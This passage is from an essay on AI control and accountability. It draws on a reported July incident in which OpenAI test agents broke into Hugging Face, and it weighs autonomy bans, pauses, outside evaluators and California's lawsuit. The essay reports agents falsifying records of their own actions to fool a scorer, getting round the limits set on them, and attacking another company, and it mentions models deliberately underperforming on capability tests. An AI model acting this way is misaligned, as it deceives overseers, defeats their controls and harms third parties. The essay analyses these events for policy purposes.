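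Yampolskiy's more interesting argument compares different kinds of control. Suppose a passenger tells a driverless car to stop. The car might brake at once, even in the middle of a motorway. It might wait until it can pull over safely. It might infer that she probably needs a toilet and drive to the next rest stop. Or it might act without orders and take her to a gym because it has concluded that she would benefit from exercise. He thinks that the first kind of control is unsafe because people give bad orders, and that each step away from it leaves the person with less control.

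We can use different kinds of control for different decisions, though. The passenger can let the car choose its lane and still have a button that stops it. Yampolskiy would answer that a system much more intelligent than us could prevent us from pressing the button, or persuade us not to.

The July attack gives this answer some support. The agents extensively researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These were small, and the agents meant to fool the scorer, not to avoid being shut down. But they should worry a developer who relies on such records to decide when to intervene.

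On the other hand, OpenAI did shut the agents down. It estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that its existing monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, if it had been running. If that is right, the attack happened because the company left out controls that would have worked. That makes it weak evidence that control is impossible, and stronger evidence that companies may not use the controls they have. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning that "might be the last one we get".

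### Agents that nobody should build

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They described five levels of autonomy, from a model whose output has no effect on how a program runs to one that writes and runs new code. They also pointed out that in 1980 American computers wrongly reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and that people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

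This position requires only two claims, that we can't yet control such agents well enough and that their benefits don't justify the risk. It doesn't require a proof that control is impossible. The attack on the researchers' own employer makes both claims more plausible than they were in 2025.

Deciding what a ban should cover is harder. A ban on every system that writes and runs new code would include the agents that translated Bun, which attacked nobody. A ban limited to agents meant to operate without human limits would not have covered OpenAI's, because OpenAI had set limits and the agents got round them. A ban would probably have to depend on what an agent could do if its limits failed, which is what developers find hardest to know. Still, a regulator could require stronger barriers for any agent that can write attack code, and wouldn't need to decide which agents are fully autonomous.

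### Pauses and outside evaluators

The companies think they can keep control if they slow down when necessary and let outsiders check their work. In September, OpenAI promised to slow or stop developing or deploying any system it finds it cannot safeguard. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

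Limits on deployment would not have prevented the July attack, since OpenAI had not deployed the model that did most of it. Effective limits also have to cover training and internal testing. OpenAI accepts that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable, and its two pauses applied to training.

But OpenAI decided for itself when each pause should end, and it says that the first caused significant costs and delays to its research. A company in that position has a reason to decide that its safeguards are good enough. Fourie discusses an alternative in which developers agree to all pause when models show signs of dangerous abilities. This would reduce the disadvantage to any one company of stopping first. The agreement would depend on tests that can detect those abilities, and he notes anecdotal evidence that models sometimes deliberately underperform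 on such tests.

Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that agents could have exploited. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting the safeguards on its released products, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. METR also admits that, while drafting its report on the attack, it considered whether harsh criticism might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions.

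A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI took credit for an independent investigation after demanding very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator with the sort of access the NTSB has. The comparison is a good one because Uber could not decide what the NTSB published about Elaine Herzberg's death, and the NTSB didn't have to worry about being invited back. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that US legislators are discussing a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

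### The decisions behind the attack

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought the first lawsuit by a state over such attacks. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that stories about "rogue" AI have obscured what people did. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, so the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him as blaming a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Johnson and Verdicchio would presumably sympathise, because they hold that people who delegate tasks to machines remain responsible for the results.

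Bonta's case is stronger for July than for May. When the first agent left a note asking for a file, hardly anyone would have expected an attack on another company two months later. But by 27 June, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious activity to agents that were sharing messages during this test. They could not have known that Hugging Face would be the target, but people can be negligent without foreseeing the details.

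OpenAI says its agents took actions "that no human directed", which is compatible with Bonta's view. If a zookeeper leaves a gate open and a tiger escapes, she has lost control of it, and the escape is her fault even though nobody told the tiger to leave. The phrase "loss of control" is misleading only if people take it to mean that nobody could have kept control.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made an extensive effort to understand the problem. He said the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). This may show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors. But if they had all identified the problem before July, OpenAI would find it harder to claim that the attack was unforeseeable.

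The two sides also disagree about some of the facts, or at least about how to present them. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own alert came first, on 19 July, and that contact with Hugging Face the next day confirmed the connection. California also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public. These incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

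Fourie observed that nobody had attributed the agents' actions in such incidents to the companies or to the developers who set up the tests. Bonta now attributes them to OpenAI, but the complaint names no individual employee. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises teams that use coding agents to decide in advance which choices an agent must refer to a person, and to record who approved what. Such a record would make it easier to find out why the test continued after 27 June. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.
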